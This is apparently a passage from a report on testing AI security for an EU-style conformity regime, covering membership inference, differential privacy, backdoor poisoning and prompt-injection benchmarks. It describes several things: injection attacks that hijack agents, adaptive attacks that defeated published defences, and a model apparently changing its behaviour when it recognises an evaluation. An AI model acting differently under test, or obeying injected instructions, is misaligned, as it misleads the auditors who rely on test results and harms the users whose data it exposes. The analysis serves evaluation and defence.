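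Carlini and colleagues proposed reporting the true positive rate at a low false positive rate instead. The tester sets the attack's threshold strictly enough that it wrongly flags, for example, at most 0.1% of non-members as members, and counts how many members it finds. The attack with 60% balanced accuracy found none. The 1% attack would score 1%, ten times the score of random guessing at that false positive rate. Their own attack found about ten times as many members at low false positive rates as earlier attacks had.

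*A Full-Pipeline Framework for Evaluating Membership Inference Attacks in Machine Learning* (2026) treats the true positive rate at a low false positive rate as the main standard for privacy audits, and reserves balanced accuracy for cases where both kinds of error are about equally serious. For copyright enforcement, where missing a member may be the more serious error, it uses the true negative rate at a low false negative rate. *ImpMIA* (2025) shows how averages can mislead, since a rival attack looked competitive on an average score but failed at low false positive rates.

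An auditor needs a lot of data to measure leakage at a low false positive rate. With 25,000 non-members, a rate of 0.1% allows 25 false alarms, which is enough for a reasonable estimate. With only 2,000 applications left out of training, a company could allow just two, which is too few. The result also depends on the attack, so a provider that tested with methods from 2020 could honestly report much less leakage than an auditor using newer ones.

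### When a model repeats its training data

Developers test for reconstruction by checking whether a model repeats text it trained on. Google tested VaultGemma, a billion-parameter language model released in 2025, this way. According to *VaultGemma* (2025), the team took about a million samples from the training data, gave the model 50 tokens from each and compared its continuation with the next 50. They counted exact matches as memorised and matches within a 10% edit distance as approximately memorised. The test detected memorisation in every earlier Gemma model in the comparison, but none in VaultGemma.

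If the samples were random, finding none in a million means the true rate could still be as high as three in a million, at the usual 95% confidence level. The training data contained 13 trillion tokens, or about 12.7 billion passages of 1,024 tokens, so that rate would amount to about 38,000 passages. The test also covers only one way of prompting the model. Google had a stronger reason for confidence than this test, because it had trained VaultGemma with differential privacy.

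### Differential privacy

Differential privacy is a mathematical limit on how much any single record can affect the result of training. Let D and D′ be two data sets that differ in one record, and let M(D) be the model that comes out of training on D. Since training involves chance, M(D) can turn out in many ways. Training is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every set B of possible outcomes,

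P( M(D) in B ) ≤ e^ε · P( M(D′) in B ) + δ

and the same holds with D and D′ swapped. The inequality has the same form as the one for machine unlearning, but here the developer secures the limit in advance and for every record. This ε has nothing to do with the ε that limits changes to an image.

Consider what the inequality means for someone whose application may be in the training data. Let B be all the models that would lead an attacker to call that person a member. The left side is then the chance of a correct accusation if the person is in the data, and the probability on the right is the chance of a false one if they aren't. The true positive rate can therefore be at most e^ε times the false positive rate, plus δ. At a false positive rate of 0.1% and with a negligible δ, the limits are:

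| ε | e^ε | Highest possible true positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.1 | 0.11% |
| 1 | 2.7 | 0.27% |
| 2 | 7.4 | 0.74% |
| 5 | 148 | 14.8% |
| 8 | 2,981 | over 99.9% |

With ε = 2, no membership inference attack, including any not yet invented, can achieve a true positive rate above 0.74% at this false positive rate. The limit holds for every applicant, however unusual. With ε = 8, the inequality by itself guarantees almost nothing at the same false positive rate, although actual attacks may succeed far less often than it allows.

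The other parameter, δ, is an allowance for failure. A method that published each record in full with probability δ, and otherwise revealed nothing, would satisfy the definition, so δ should be well below one divided by the number of records.

Developers usually meet the definition by changing training. At each step, the software caps how far any one example can shift the parameters, then adds enough random noise to hide a shift of that size. The proof relies on the cap and the noise and requires no assumptions about the attack. Similarly, the certificate from randomised smoothing requires no assumptions about how a classifier works.

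### The values for a released model

VaultGemma's guarantee is ε ≤ 2 and δ ≤ 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰. When Google released it, it was the largest language model with published parameters to have been trained with differential privacy from the start. The ε is strict enough to provide meaningful protection, but the δ is less reassuring. Multiplying it by 12.7 billion passages gives about 1.4, so the careless method above would expose one or two passages on average. Adding noise doesn't fail in that all-or-nothing way, but the two published numbers alone don't rule out such a failure.

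The guarantee also depends on what counts as a record. For VaultGemma, a record is a passage of 1,024 tokens. The team sampled some documents up to seven times, and each repeated passage counts as a separate record under the guarantee. For a passage that occurs seven times, the limit on ε grows to 7 × 2 = 14, and e¹⁴ is about 1.2 million, so the formal guarantee provides no protection. The same problem affects a person whose address appears on hundreds of web pages. For the application sorter, a sensible standard would count everything one applicant ever submitted as a single record.

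Private training made VaultGemma less capable. Google compares its usefulness to that of ordinary models from about five years earlier. On TriviaQA, a quiz benchmark, it scored 11.24, against 39.75 for an ordinary Gemma model of the same size and 6.00 for GPT-2, which dates from 2019. Private training works best when each step averages over many examples, because the noise then matters less. VaultGemma used about 518,000 passages per step. A company with 20,000 past applications can't average over that many, and would have to accept a less accurate sorter or a larger ε.

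Many developers apply differential privacy only to fine-tuning, which takes much less compute. The VaultGemma team warns that this can create a false sense of security, because the guarantee doesn't cover anything the model memorised earlier. If the application sorter is built on another company's language model, its provider could prove a limit for the applicants and still be unable to promise anything to the people in the original training data.

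### What the guarantee does not cover

Differential privacy protects only the training data. VaultGemma's guarantee holds even though Google put the model's parameters online for anyone to download. A model trained this way can still be easy to steal or copy, and an adversarial example can still fool it. The guarantee also doesn't cover documents that a system looks up while in use. A recruiter's AI assistant could leak a candidate's reference word for word from the documents it searches, even if its developer had trained the model with an ε of 0.1.

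It also lets an outsider draw conclusions that don't depend on any one person's record. If the sorter has learned from thousands of applications that the company rarely hires people without a degree, an outsider can infer that a particular candidate without one was probably rejected, even if that candidate's record was never in the data.

Within these limits, differential privacy comes closer to a measurable requirement than any other protection against leaks. Its privacy loss, ε, can be calculated and given a maximum, although Article 15(5) of the AI Act sets none. An assessor can't work out ε from the finished model and has to check the training software, the sampling and the calculation, any of which may contain a mistake. But an attack can expose a false claim. If an auditor tested a sorter with a claimed ε of 2 and identified 5% of training-set members at a false positive rate of 0.1%,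 in a sample large enough to exclude luck, the claim would be wrong, because an ε of 2 allows at most 0.74% at that false positive rate.

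## Why results for different attacks do not add up to one score

A single security score would help a company choose between two versions of a model, or a regulator compare two products. The sceptic's second premise is that nobody can produce one, because results for different kinds of attack do not fit on one scale. The premise is largely right, but it supports less of the sceptic's conclusion than it seems to.

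### Records, queries and percentages

Testers report resistance to the main attacks in quite different units:

| Attack | Typical result | Unit | Better when |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data poisoning | Corrupted records needed for a working backdoor | Records | Higher |
| Adversarial examples | Certified radius, or robust accuracy at a fixed limit | Size of change, or share of inputs | Higher |
| Prompt injection | Attack success rate for a fixed number of attempts | Share of attempts or of scenarios | Lower |
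| Model extraction | Queries needed for a copy of a given fidelity | Queries | Higher |
| Membership inference | True positive rate at a fixed false positive rate | Share of training-set members | Lower |
| Any leak about a single record | The ε of differential privacy | None (the logarithm of a ratio of probabilities) | Lower |

Corrupted records and queries cannot be added into one score because they have no common unit. Suppose one system withstands 200 corrupted records and 50,000 queries, and another withstands 300 corrupted records and 30,000 queries. These numbers alone do not show which system is more secure.

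Several of the results are percentages, but their average would be meaningless because they measure different things. *Amulet* (Waheed, Duddu and Szyller, 2025) presents software that runs many attacks through one interface but measures each in its own way. For one type of image classifier, trained on photographs of faces, it reports 10% robust accuracy, 96% success for a backdoor and 95% fidelity for a stolen copy. It also reports 57% balanced accuracy for attribute inference, in which an attacker guesses something about a person that the data leave out, such as sex.

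One reason is that a higher robust accuracy is better for security, while higher values of the other three figures are worse. Replacing robust accuracy with the error rate of 90% fixes that, but the figures still have different baselines. Random guessing gives a balanced accuracy of 50%, whereas fidelity is at least 82% here because the original and the copy each classified about 91% of the pictures correctly.

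### Two versions of a CV-screening tool

Suppose the company behind the application sorter has two versions and can release only one. According to *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues, 2026), such software typically extracts information from each CV, converts it into numbers, scores the candidates and draws up a shortlist. A recruiter makes the final decision from that shortlist, so a dishonest candidate needs to get onto it. The test results below are invented, and lower is better in every row.

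| Test | Version A | Version B |
|---|---|---|
| Poisoning: share of decisions that change after a contractor corrupts 20 training records | 4% | 6% |
| Hidden text: share of unsuitable candidates who reach the shortlist by adding text that only the software reads | 30% | 14% |
| Leakage: share of past applicants whom membership inference identifies at a false positive rate of 0.1% | 1% | 13% |

Version A is better on poisoning and leakage, and Version B is better on hidden text. To get one score, the company has to choose weights w and calculate

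total = w₁ · poisoning + w₂ · hidden text + w₃ · leakage

| Weights for poisoning, hidden text and leakage | Total for A | Total for B | Better version |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20%, 50%, 30% | 16.1 | 12.1 | B |
| 20%, 30%, 50% | 10.3 | 11.9 | A |
| Equal | 11.7 | 11.0 | B |
| Equal, after dividing each result by the worse of the two | 0.58 | 0.82 | A |

A recruitment manager who worries about unsuitable hires might choose the weights in the first row, and a data protection officer might choose those in the second. Both use the same measurements, so more precise tests would not settle their disagreement. If poisoning keeps its weight of 20%, the ranking reverses when the weight on hidden text drops below about 36%.

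Even equal weights can favour either version, depending on how the results are scaled. Version B scores better on the raw percentages, mainly because the hidden-text figures are the largest. If each result is divided by the worse of the two versions' results for that attack, the hidden-text figures lose that advantage and Version A scores better.

The company could multiply the results instead of adding them. The ranking would not depend on the units, and Version A would win (4 × 30 × 1 = 120, against 6 × 14 × 13 = 1,092). But multiplying treats halving any result as equally good, which is a value judgement. Cutting leakage from 2% to 1% would count as much as cutting the success rate of hidden text from 60% to 30%. A company that disagreed could raise each result to a power before multiplying, but the powers are weights too, and powers of 0.1, 0.8 and 0.1 would make Version B win again.

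If Version B had also matched Version A on poisoning and leakage, it would have scored higher under any positive weights. Choosing between two versions requires weights only when each is better on at least one measure.

### Could anyone measure the weights?

The most natural way to justify weights is to estimate the expected harm from each kind of attack:

expected harm = attempts per year × share that succeed × harm per success

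This puts everything on one scale, such as euros a year, but a security test measures only the middle factor, the share of attempts that succeed. The company has to estimate how many candidates will try hidden text and how much harm a leak of a past applicant's record does.

Huwyler proposes a procedure of this kind. An organisation estimates how often each threat will occur and how much it will cost, simulates the combined losses many times, and sets aside a reserve. The estimates come from "expert-derived parameters and historical data". Insurers have plenty of historical data on cars and house fires, but Huwyler notes that the usual databases of software vulnerabilities don't track how often AI algorithms fail. Even a good database would miss some leaks, because victims may never notice them.

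Money is a reasonable scale when a company sets its own reserves, but it works less well for a legal requirement, because most of the harm may fall on other people. Huwyler also distinguishes the harm to society that regulators consider from an organisation's own exposure. If a leak reveals that 500 people once applied for a job, the company may lose nothing unless someone sues or an authority fines it. A regulator could publish a price for each leaked record, and every tester would then get the same total, but the price would still be a judgement about harm.

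### As weak as its weakest part

Security engineers often avoid averages, because a strong defense against one attack helps little if another attack succeeds. They would judge each version by its worst result. On the raw percentages, that is 30% for Version A and 14% for Version B, so Version B is better.

This rule also needs a common scale for deciding which result is worst. Suppose the company would tolerate 10% on poisoning, 50% on hidden text and 5% on leakage. It could divide each result by the tolerable level and take the largest ratio. Version A's largest ratio is 0.6, for hidden text, and Version B's is 2.6, for leakage, so Version A now ranks higher. The tolerable levels have the same effect as the weights that the rule removed from the formula.

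The comparison with a chain also holds only if one attacker is looking for one way in. A job candidate gains nothing from learning who applied last year, so the level of protection against membership inference does not affect how hard that candidate's task is.

The attacker's cost is a sensible common scale for comparing attacks by a single attacker with a single goal. If bribing a contractor costs €5,000 and adding hidden text costs nothing, hidden text is the weakest part for that candidate. A tester could report the cheapest known route for each goal, but three goals would still produce three numbers.

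### Stronger against one attack, weaker against another

Research since 2019 has found many cases where a new defence does not make a system more secure in every respect. If each new defence did, the latest version would usually do best on every test, and weights would matter less.

In *Privacy Risks of Securing Machine Learning Models against Adversarial Examples*, Song, Shokri and Mittal (2019) tested how six defences against adversarial examples affected membership inference. They trained image classifiers with and without each defence, then tried to tell training images from new ones using the classifier's confidence.

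On CIFAR-10, adversarial training raised robust accuracy from 0% to 46.61%, but it also raised the accuracy of membership inference from 57.43% to 75.67%. Leakage grew with the size of the changes that the classifier learned to withstand. Membership inference was 66.54% accurate at a limit of 2/255, 72.43% at 4/255, and 75.67% at the usual limit of 8/255. On a set of face pictures, a provably robust defence increased the attack's advantage over guessing 4.5 times.

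This is probably because adversarial training teaches a model to give stable answers around its training examples, and this stability carries over only partly to new pictures. The CIFAR-10 classifier withstood attacks on 96% of its training pictures but only 47% of new ones, and an attacker can exploit that gap. The provable defences did not increase leakage on a set of clothing pictures, and this exception supports the explanation because those classifiers had fitted their training data poorly.

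Jamie Hayes soon showed that the conflict is not inevitable. Hayes (2020), in *Trade-offs between membership privacy & adversarially robust learning*, analysed a simple problem with two classes of random points, whose averages are +μ and −μ on every feature. The risk of membership inference depends on the loss gap, the difference between a model's average error on new data and on training data. If the spread of the points is also μ, the gap after ordinary training on n examples is proportional to

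e^(−n/2)

and the gap after adversarial training with changes of up to ε is proportional, with the same constant, to

e^(−n(1+k)²/2) + e^(−n(1−k)²/2) − e^(−n/2), where k = ε/μ

With n = 10 and k = 0.5, adversarial training makes the gap about 42 times as large. With k = 2, the last two terms cancel, and the gap is smaller than after ordinary training, whatever the value of n.

The favourable case is a little artificial, since a change of 2μ is enough to move the average of one class onto the other. But Hayes found the same effect on CIFAR-10 at the usual limit of 8/255, when the training set contained only 200 to 500 pictures. With larger training sets, the robust models leaked more, as Song and colleagues had found. The same defence might therefore have opposite effects for a company with a few hundred past applications and one with 50,000.

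Later work has made the conflict less severe. *DeMem* (Luo and Li, 2024) used the stricter measure of leakage, the true positive rate at a false positive rate of 0.1%. By this measure, an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 classifier revealed the membership of 20.29% of its training examples. Adding a training penalty that discourages the model from memorising unusual examples reduced leakage to 12.39%, and robust accuracy fell by only 0.93 percentage points, to 35.03%. That is a large reduction for a small loss of accuracy, though 12.39% is still far above the 0.1% that guessing would achieve. On CIFAR-100, a harder test, the penalty reduced leakage only from 67.23% to 64.65%.

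A developer can't simply add up the benefits of two defences that work well separately. On CIFAR-10, combining adversarial training with the noisy training used for differential privacy lowered accuracy on unaltered pictures from 81.34% to 38.64% and robust accuracy from 35.96% to 23.94%.

### No fixed exchange rate

Defences against leaks can in turn make a model less robust. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (Torp, Smith and Breuer, 2026) studies attacks that reconstruct faces from a face-recognition model. It measures leakage as the share of reconstructions that a separate classifier recognises as the right person. One defence, which uses the private pictures only for fine-tuning, cut leakage from 88.2% to 19.0%. It also cut robust accuracy against changes of only 0.0005, on a scale from 0 to 1, from 89.9% to 0%.

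A tester who used only the standard limit of 8/255 would have missed this, because the model scored 0% at that limit with or without the defence. But a change of 0.0005 is about an eighth of one colour step, too small for an ordinary image file to store, so the result is better evidence about what the model had learned than about the danger from real attackers.

Torp and colleagues also used 18 models to estimate how much robustness is lost as privacy improves. One percentage point less leakage was associated with a loss of 0.31, 5.4 or 0.91 points of robust accuracy, depending on the size of change they allowed. The 95% interval for the 5.4 estimate ran from 2.9 to 58.3. Anyone using this trade-off to set the weights in a combined score would have to choose among these figures. The pattern also disappeared for defences that work by disrupting the attacker's search.

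Some defences help against an attack they were not designed for. In *Excess Capacity and Backdoor Poisoning* (2021), a backdoor worked every time after ordinary training but at most 5% of the time after adversarial training. Waheed and colleagues trained a language model with three billion parameters on 67,349 short texts, some of which contained a backdoor trigger, and tested whether differential privacy would suppress the backdoor:

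| Poisoned texts | Success rate after ordinary training | Success rate after private training with ε = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 67 | 98.9% | 2.0% |
| 673 | 99.95% | 50.2% |
| 3,367 | 100% | 98.6% |

Differential privacy would seem an excellent defence against poisoning to a tester who tried only 67 poisoned texts, but useless to one who tried only 3,367. The researchers also observed the protection at 67 texts rather than proving it, because the formal limit for 67 records together is a factor of e^67.

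Duddu, Szyller and Asokan (2023), in *SoK: Unintended Interactions among Machine Learning Defenses and Risks*, conjecture that overfitting and memorisation explain these side effects. Torp and colleagues dispute this for face reconstruction. They deleted almost 98% of the pixels in each training picture before training, yet the separate classifier still recognised 59% of the reconstructed faces, compared with 63% of those reconstructed from an undefended model of similar accuracy. Both views could be right, because reconstructing a typical picture of someone is a different attack from recognising a particular training record.

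For now, developers have to test how each defence affects other risks. *One Risk Down, Another Up* (2025) warns that the provider of a language model may check a new defence only against its intended target and gain a false sense of safety. It recommends audits that cover several risks at once. Waheed and colleagues found that the strength and even the direction of side effects varied with the data, the model and the settings.

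### Cars pass many tests

Car engineers are used to results that do not add up to one score. Before a new type of car goes on sale in the EU, it has to pass tests of its brakes, crash protection, exhaust, noise and lights. Braking distance is measured in metres and noise in decibels, and nobody adds them together. The car has to meet every limit, so one with excellent brakes still fails if its exhaust is too dirty. Consumer organisations condense crash tests into stars, but a manufacturer can sell a car without any stars.

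A standard for AI systems could likewise set a limit for each kind of attack, and a system would pass if every result was within its limit. With the tolerable levels above (10%, 50% and 5%), Version A passes and Version B fails on leakage. Two laboratories can reach this verdict without agreeing on whether leakage matters more than hidden text.

Such a battery can count as a single objective test, because one fixed procedure can have several parts. The premise about scales therefore rules out a single score but not a single objective test.

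The limits are judgements too, and different limits can reverse the verdict. If the standard allowed 20% on hidden text and 15% on leakage, Version B would pass and Version A would fail. But testing can still be objective as long as everyone applies the same limits. Limits on exhaust fumes are also judgements, and a laboratory can still measure objectively whether a car meets them.

Trade-offs between defences don't rule out a battery of tests either. Car manufacturers have to meet both safety and fuel-consumption rules, even though a heavier frame can protect passengers and increase fuel consumption. But the experiments suggest three conditions. All the tests should use the same frozen version of the system, because otherwise a provider could test one version for robustness and another for leakage. The provider should repeat the whole battery after adding a defence. Whoever sets the limits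 should also check that at least one useful system can meet them all. This is far from certain, given the poor results of combining adversarial training with differential privacy.

The objection does not refute the narrower claim about scores. If two systems both pass every test, or each fails a different one, the results do not show which is more secure overall. A provider who advertises a new version as "30% more secure" has either chosen weights for the different attacks or measured only one kind. A battery of tests may also have gaps. Punzi and colleagues point out that companies building recruitment software on another company's model may struggle to get the technical information they need to show compliance. Such a company might have no result for poisoning, and good results on hidden text and leakage would not show whether its system resists poisoning.

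The sceptic needs two further claims to conclude that no objective test can establish security. One is that the list of attacks is open-ended, so any fixed set of tests will leave some out. The trade-off experiments give this claim some support, because they show that a good result against one attack may come with a bad result against another. Passing ten tests is therefore weak evidence of security against an eleventh attack that nobody has thought of yet.

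The other claim is that attackers adapt. A candidate who learns which hidden texts a laboratory tried can write a different one, whereas a wet road stays the same after an engineer publishes the braking test.

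## Why passing a test does not show that a system is secure

Suppose a laboratory draws 300 doctored CVs at random from a large collection, and the application sorter handles them all correctly. According to the sceptic's third premise, this pass is evidence only about the attackers the laboratory simulated. How far that is true depends on what the 300 CVs show.

### Random inputs and chosen inputs

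If the sorter fails on a share p of the collection, the chance of seeing no failure in 300 random draws is (1 − p)³⁰⁰. For p = 1%, this is

0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05

The laboratory can therefore state with 95% confidence that the sorter fails on less than about 1% of the collection. In general, n trials without a failure give an upper limit of roughly 3/n on the failure rate at that confidence level, so a limit ten times as strict requires ten times as many trials.

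The statement holds only for CVs drawn in the same way from the same collection. It may not hold for next year's CVs, and it gives no assurance about a CV that someone wrote to beat the sorter. Imagine that one CV in a million in the collection gets an unsuitable candidate onto the shortlist. The laboratory has a 0.03% chance of drawing it, and its statement about the collection is true. But a candidate who finds that CV can submit it every time and pass it on to friends. Random testing measures how common dangerous inputs are, while an attacker needs only one that is possible to find. (With a backdoor, the collection may not contain the trigger at all.)

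A model that passes an accuracy test in normal conditions can fall far below the pass mark under attack. *Towards Secure AI Systems* (von Twickel, 2023) describes how auditors at the BSI, Germany's federal cybersecurity office, tried out a pass mark of 90% accuracy on a model that recognises traffic signs. The model normally got more than 99% of signs right. In heavy rain it got 78.72% of 2,580 pictures right. Under a standard attack, which unlike rain is designed to exploit the model's weaknesses, it got 21.40% right.

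### Repeated attempts

Attackers who fail can usually try again. If each attempt succeeds with probability p and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

With p = 1%, the chance of at least one success is 63% in 100 independent attempts and 95% in 300. A defense that rarely fails on a single attempt can therefore offer very little protection against an attacker who keeps trying.

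Independence means that the result of one attempt doesn't change the odds of the next, and real attacks often violate it. If a candidate submits the same CV a hundred times to a sorter that always gives the same answer, the hundred attempts are no more likely to succeed than one. A candidate who learns something from each rejection does better than the formula predicts, while one whose account the provider closes after five suspicious CVs does worse. However, an attacker can also spread attempts over many victims. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 points out that one malicious email, sent to a thousand inboxes, compromises every AI agent that summarises it.

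Figures in the same document show how badly the formula can fail. Shade, Gray Swan's automated attacker, made 200 prompt injection attempts in each of 40 coding scenarios, and 9.26% of all attempts succeeded. If each attempt had independently had that chance of success, the probability of all 200 failing in a given scenario would have been about one in 275 million. In fact, all 200 failed in nine of the 40 scenarios. Some scenarios must have been much easier to break than others, so the average success rate described few of them well.

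Anthropic then added probes, which inspect incoming content for injected instructions. The share of successful attempts fell by 78%, to 2.05%, but the number of broken scenarios fell by only 42%, from 31 to 18. For a company that uses the model, the number of broken scenarios is probably the better measure of risk, since one successful attempt can be enough to lose its data.

A tester who doesn't know how the attempts depend on each other can still use a cruder limit. The chance of at least one success is at most the sum of the chances of the individual attempts. For 100 attempts at 1% each, the sum is 100%, so the limit rules nothing out. To keep the sum below 1%, the average chance per attempt would have to be below 0.01%. Supporting that figure would take about 30,000 trials without a success, and the trials would have to resemble the attacker's attempts.

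### Defences that failed when attackers adapted

An adaptive attacker knows the defence and chooses the attack accordingly. The longest record of testing with such attackers comes from research on image classifiers, and the results are discouraging. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine defences from ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference. All nine were reported to be robust against attackers with full knowledge of the model, but none had been proven robust. Athalye and colleagues circumvented six completely and one partially, within the limits that each defence's inventors had set for the attacker.

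The usual attacks search for a harmful change to a picture by following the gradient, which indicates how the model's error responds to small changes in the input. Seven of the defences disrupted the gradient, so the search failed to find harmful changes that still existed. Better searches found them. Against these searches, four of the seven defences had 0% accuracy on their own.

The other two defences used adversarial training, and one of them kept an accuracy of 47%. RobustBench still lists a 2018 defence of this kind, with a robust accuracy only slightly lower. A result that has survived years of attempts to overturn it deserves some trust, for the same reason that people trust AES, but a newly published result hasn't been through those attempts yet.

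Inventors responded by running adaptive attacks on their own defences. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) reports that the share who did so rose from almost none in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. Tramèr and colleagues examined 13 recent defences from three leading conferences and circumvented all 13. They chose the defences to illustrate different ideas, so this doesn't mean that every published defence fails. But they dropped none of their initial selection, and they needed no new technical tools. Many inventors had tested their defences with attacks designed for somebody else's.

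Tramèr and colleagues concluded that adaptive attacks "cannot be automated" and have to be designed for each defence. This is a serious problem for a conformity test, which has to be fixed in advance. If the laboratory designs a new attack for every product, the verdict depends on how good its staff are at attacking. Automated attackers such as Shade have improved on those available in 2020, but even Shade draws on insights from people.

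A standard could instead list warning signs of a bad evaluation. Athalye and colleagues described five signs that a defence merely disrupts the search, such as attacks that do no better when allowed larger changes. Other researchers began to treat the absence of all five as proof that a defence was sound. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022), in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, object that the signs can't serve as a conclusive test because they don't cover every case.

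The signs are still useful for catching mistakes. *Cutting through buggy adversarial example defenses* (2024) describes Sabre, a defence that failed after one line of code was corrected. Sabre's inventors had tried no adaptive attack, and in their results the model withstood a 100-step search better than a one-step search. That result is one of the five signs, and a reviewer with the list could have spotted it.

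In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) bypassed 12 recent defences for language models. Their attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of these defences, although most of the original evaluations had reported attack success rates near zero.

Proofs are an exception to the premise. Athalye and colleagues excluded two defences from their study because both came with proofs. A certificate from randomised smoothing or a guarantee of differential privacy covers every attacker within its stated limits, including those nobody simulated. The premise holds for tests that consist of trying attacks, the only tests available for most language models.

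### What the attacker knows and can spend

Anthropic's results for Fable 5.1 vary enormously with the attacker:

| Attacker | Attempts | Success |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed list of attacks, all settings | 1 | 0.1% |
| Fixed list, all settings | 15 | 1.0% |
| Fixed list, coding only | 15 | 0.3% |
| Shade, coding | 200 per scenario | 31 of 40 scenarios |
| Shade, coding, with probes | 200 per scenario | 18 of 40 scenarios |

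The scenarios differ too, so the table doesn't isolate the effect of knowledge or budget. But a provider could truthfully advertise either 0.3% or 31 out of 40 as its result for prompt injection in coding.

The fixed list contains 1,804 attacks that Gray Swan chose from public competitions because they worked on many models. Models that were targets in the competitions tend to do worse on the list, since participants tailored their attacks to those models. Anthropic therefore reports results only for models that were not targets. This makes the comparison fairer, but the scores then measure how well a model resists attacks developed against other models.

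Shade had practised on the 40 scenarios, though only against earlier Claude models. Anthropic calls this test deliberately permissive, because real attackers usually don't know the system they are attacking and risk being detected with every attempt. That is reasonable for a stranger who plants instructions on a web page, but less so for an attacker who can buy access to the same model and practise in private. Such an attacker might even do better than Shade, which never trained against Fable 5.1.

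The choice of attacker can also change which model looks safer. On the fixed list, Fable 5.1 had a lower attack success rate than Claude Opus 5 after 15 attempts (1.0% compared with 4.8%). Against Shade, it had a higher one (9.26% of attempts compared with 2.68%). Different tasks may explain some of this, because the fixed list also covers other tool use and operating a computer through its screen. Still, a buyer who saw only one test could pick the wrong model for coding.

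A requirement for this kind of test would have to state how many attempts the attacker gets, what the attacker knows, and which models the attacker may practise on. Two laboratories could then at least measure the same thing. Choosing realistic settings is harder, because it requires predicting who will attack the system and how much effort they will make.

### How test results go out of date

An AI system's security test result can become obsolete within a month even if nobody changes the system, because attackers keep finding new attacks. By contrast, a lift cable that carries ten times its load today will very probably do so next month. The Decoder, a technology news site, reported that attacks on Opus 5 in Gray Swan's benchmark had a 2.0% success rate after 15 attempts. Anthropic's September document gives the figure as 4.8%, after Anthropic added nine scenarios and 670 attacks to its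 report. Some of the new scenarios may be harder for the model, so new attacks may not account for the whole increase. But a regulator with a limit of 3% would have passed Opus 5 on the earlier version and failed it on the later one.

A test result may also no longer apply after the model is updated. Anthropic published the Fable 5.1 results on 1 September 2026 and announced the model's successor ten weeks later, on 9 November, in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). An application built on the model may get new parameters several times a year, and each time its resistance to the old attacks is unknown. A conformity assessment that takes longer than ten weeks could be out of date before it is finished.

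The system can also change while the model stays the same. Suppose a company tests a recruiter's AI assistant that can only read references, so instructions hidden in a reference can at worst distort its summaries. If the company later lets the assistant send email, the same instructions might get it to send other candidates' files to an outsider, which the earlier test could not have detected. Systems that keep learning in use can change without any such decision, and ETSI warns that their security properties can degrade at runtime.

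Testing a model alone can miss weaknesses that arise when it works with other software. ETSI accepts that the integration of machine-learning components with the rest of a system needs testing, but its guidance covers testing the components and leaves integration to other documents. Anthropic's results show how hard it is to tell what a test has measured. In the coding part of Gray Swan's benchmark, safety filters sent about half of Fable 5.1's runs to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, so the coding score reflects both models. Gray Swan also found that some earlier runs labelled "without thinking" had used extended reasoning because a default setting had changed.

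A model may also behave differently when it detects a test. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) discusses an audit of Claude Mythos 5.2's general behaviour, which did not measure resistance to attack. In 43% of the transcripts, the model's internal activity suggested that it had registered the situation as a test and that this had influenced a choice. cheema complains that Anthropic barely estimates how much the behaviour changed or in which direction. Volkswagen's diesel software similarly recognised emissions tests and reduced exhaust fumes only during those tests. Engineers designed the software to do this, whereas a language model can learn to recognise tests without anybody intending it.

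### Ordinary software has bugs too

One could object that if a passed test were worthless for AI because it can't rule out every attack, it would be worthless for ordinary software too. Nobody can test a banking app on every possible input, and programmers have long accepted that testing can reveal bugs but can't prove that none remain. Regulators and customers rely on tested software anyway.

The reply is right about what a single test can prove, but the bigger difference appears after someone finds a weakness. Suppose an older CV program with handwritten rules crashes on names of more than 255 characters. A programmer can find the faulty line, correct it and try some long names. A colleague can read the new line and confirm that it handles every long name, including ones nobody has tried. The programmer then reruns the test after each update, so the bug is unlikely to return unnoticed.

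Developers usually repair a vulnerability in a trained model through adversarial training on examples of the attack, because there is no faulty line of code to correct. This training can change any of the model's parameters. Developers can then check that the known attack fails, but nobody can read the parameters and confirm that every rewording of it fails too.

Even retesting the known attack takes more work, because a language model may respond differently to the same input each time. If an attack used to succeed 2% of the time, it must fail 149 times in a row before the developer can be 95% confident that the rate is now lower. For the crash on long names, one run before the fix and one after would usually be enough.

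Retraining a model on more attacks doesn't reliably protect it better. *PIPETTE* (2026) describes an experiment with two automated attack tools and 560 practice tasks. One tool collected 7,132 successful prompt injections and the other 4,282, as Zorz reports in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (2026). The researchers retrained a copy of the same small language model on each collection, then tried three unfamiliar attacks on both copies. The most successful attack hijacked the copy trained on the larger collection in 19 of 40 tasks and the other copy in 11.

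A difference of eight tasks could be partly luck, and the researchers had picked tasks on which the unprotected model was already weak. But the larger collection produced the weaker repair in three of the four set-ups they tried. They attribute this to the tools repeatedly rewording a few successful tricks, which added examples to the collection but not many new kinds of attack.

A repair can also create a weakness elsewhere. *AutoPI* (2026) cites an experiment in which extra training on two types of attack raised the success rate of an unfamiliar type from 25.7% to 30.7%. It also describes Anthropic's finding that training early versions of a model to recognise injections in the results of software tools had made them more likely to follow instructions planted in text that a user pasted in. Fixes to ordinary software can also cause bugs, but programmers can often trace which parts of the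 program use the changed line and test those.

Better repairs are possible. *PIPETTE* rewarded its attack tool for finding new techniques and trained the model to check whether each action served the user's request. Off-the-shelf attacks then succeeded less than 0.5% of the time on average, and attackers who kept rewriting their injections for about 250 attempts broke at most 10% of the 40 weak tasks. One repaired model completed slightly more ordinary tasks than before, 64.95% compared with 61.86%. These repairs greatly reduce the risk, but they don't eliminate the vulnerability as the corrected line does.

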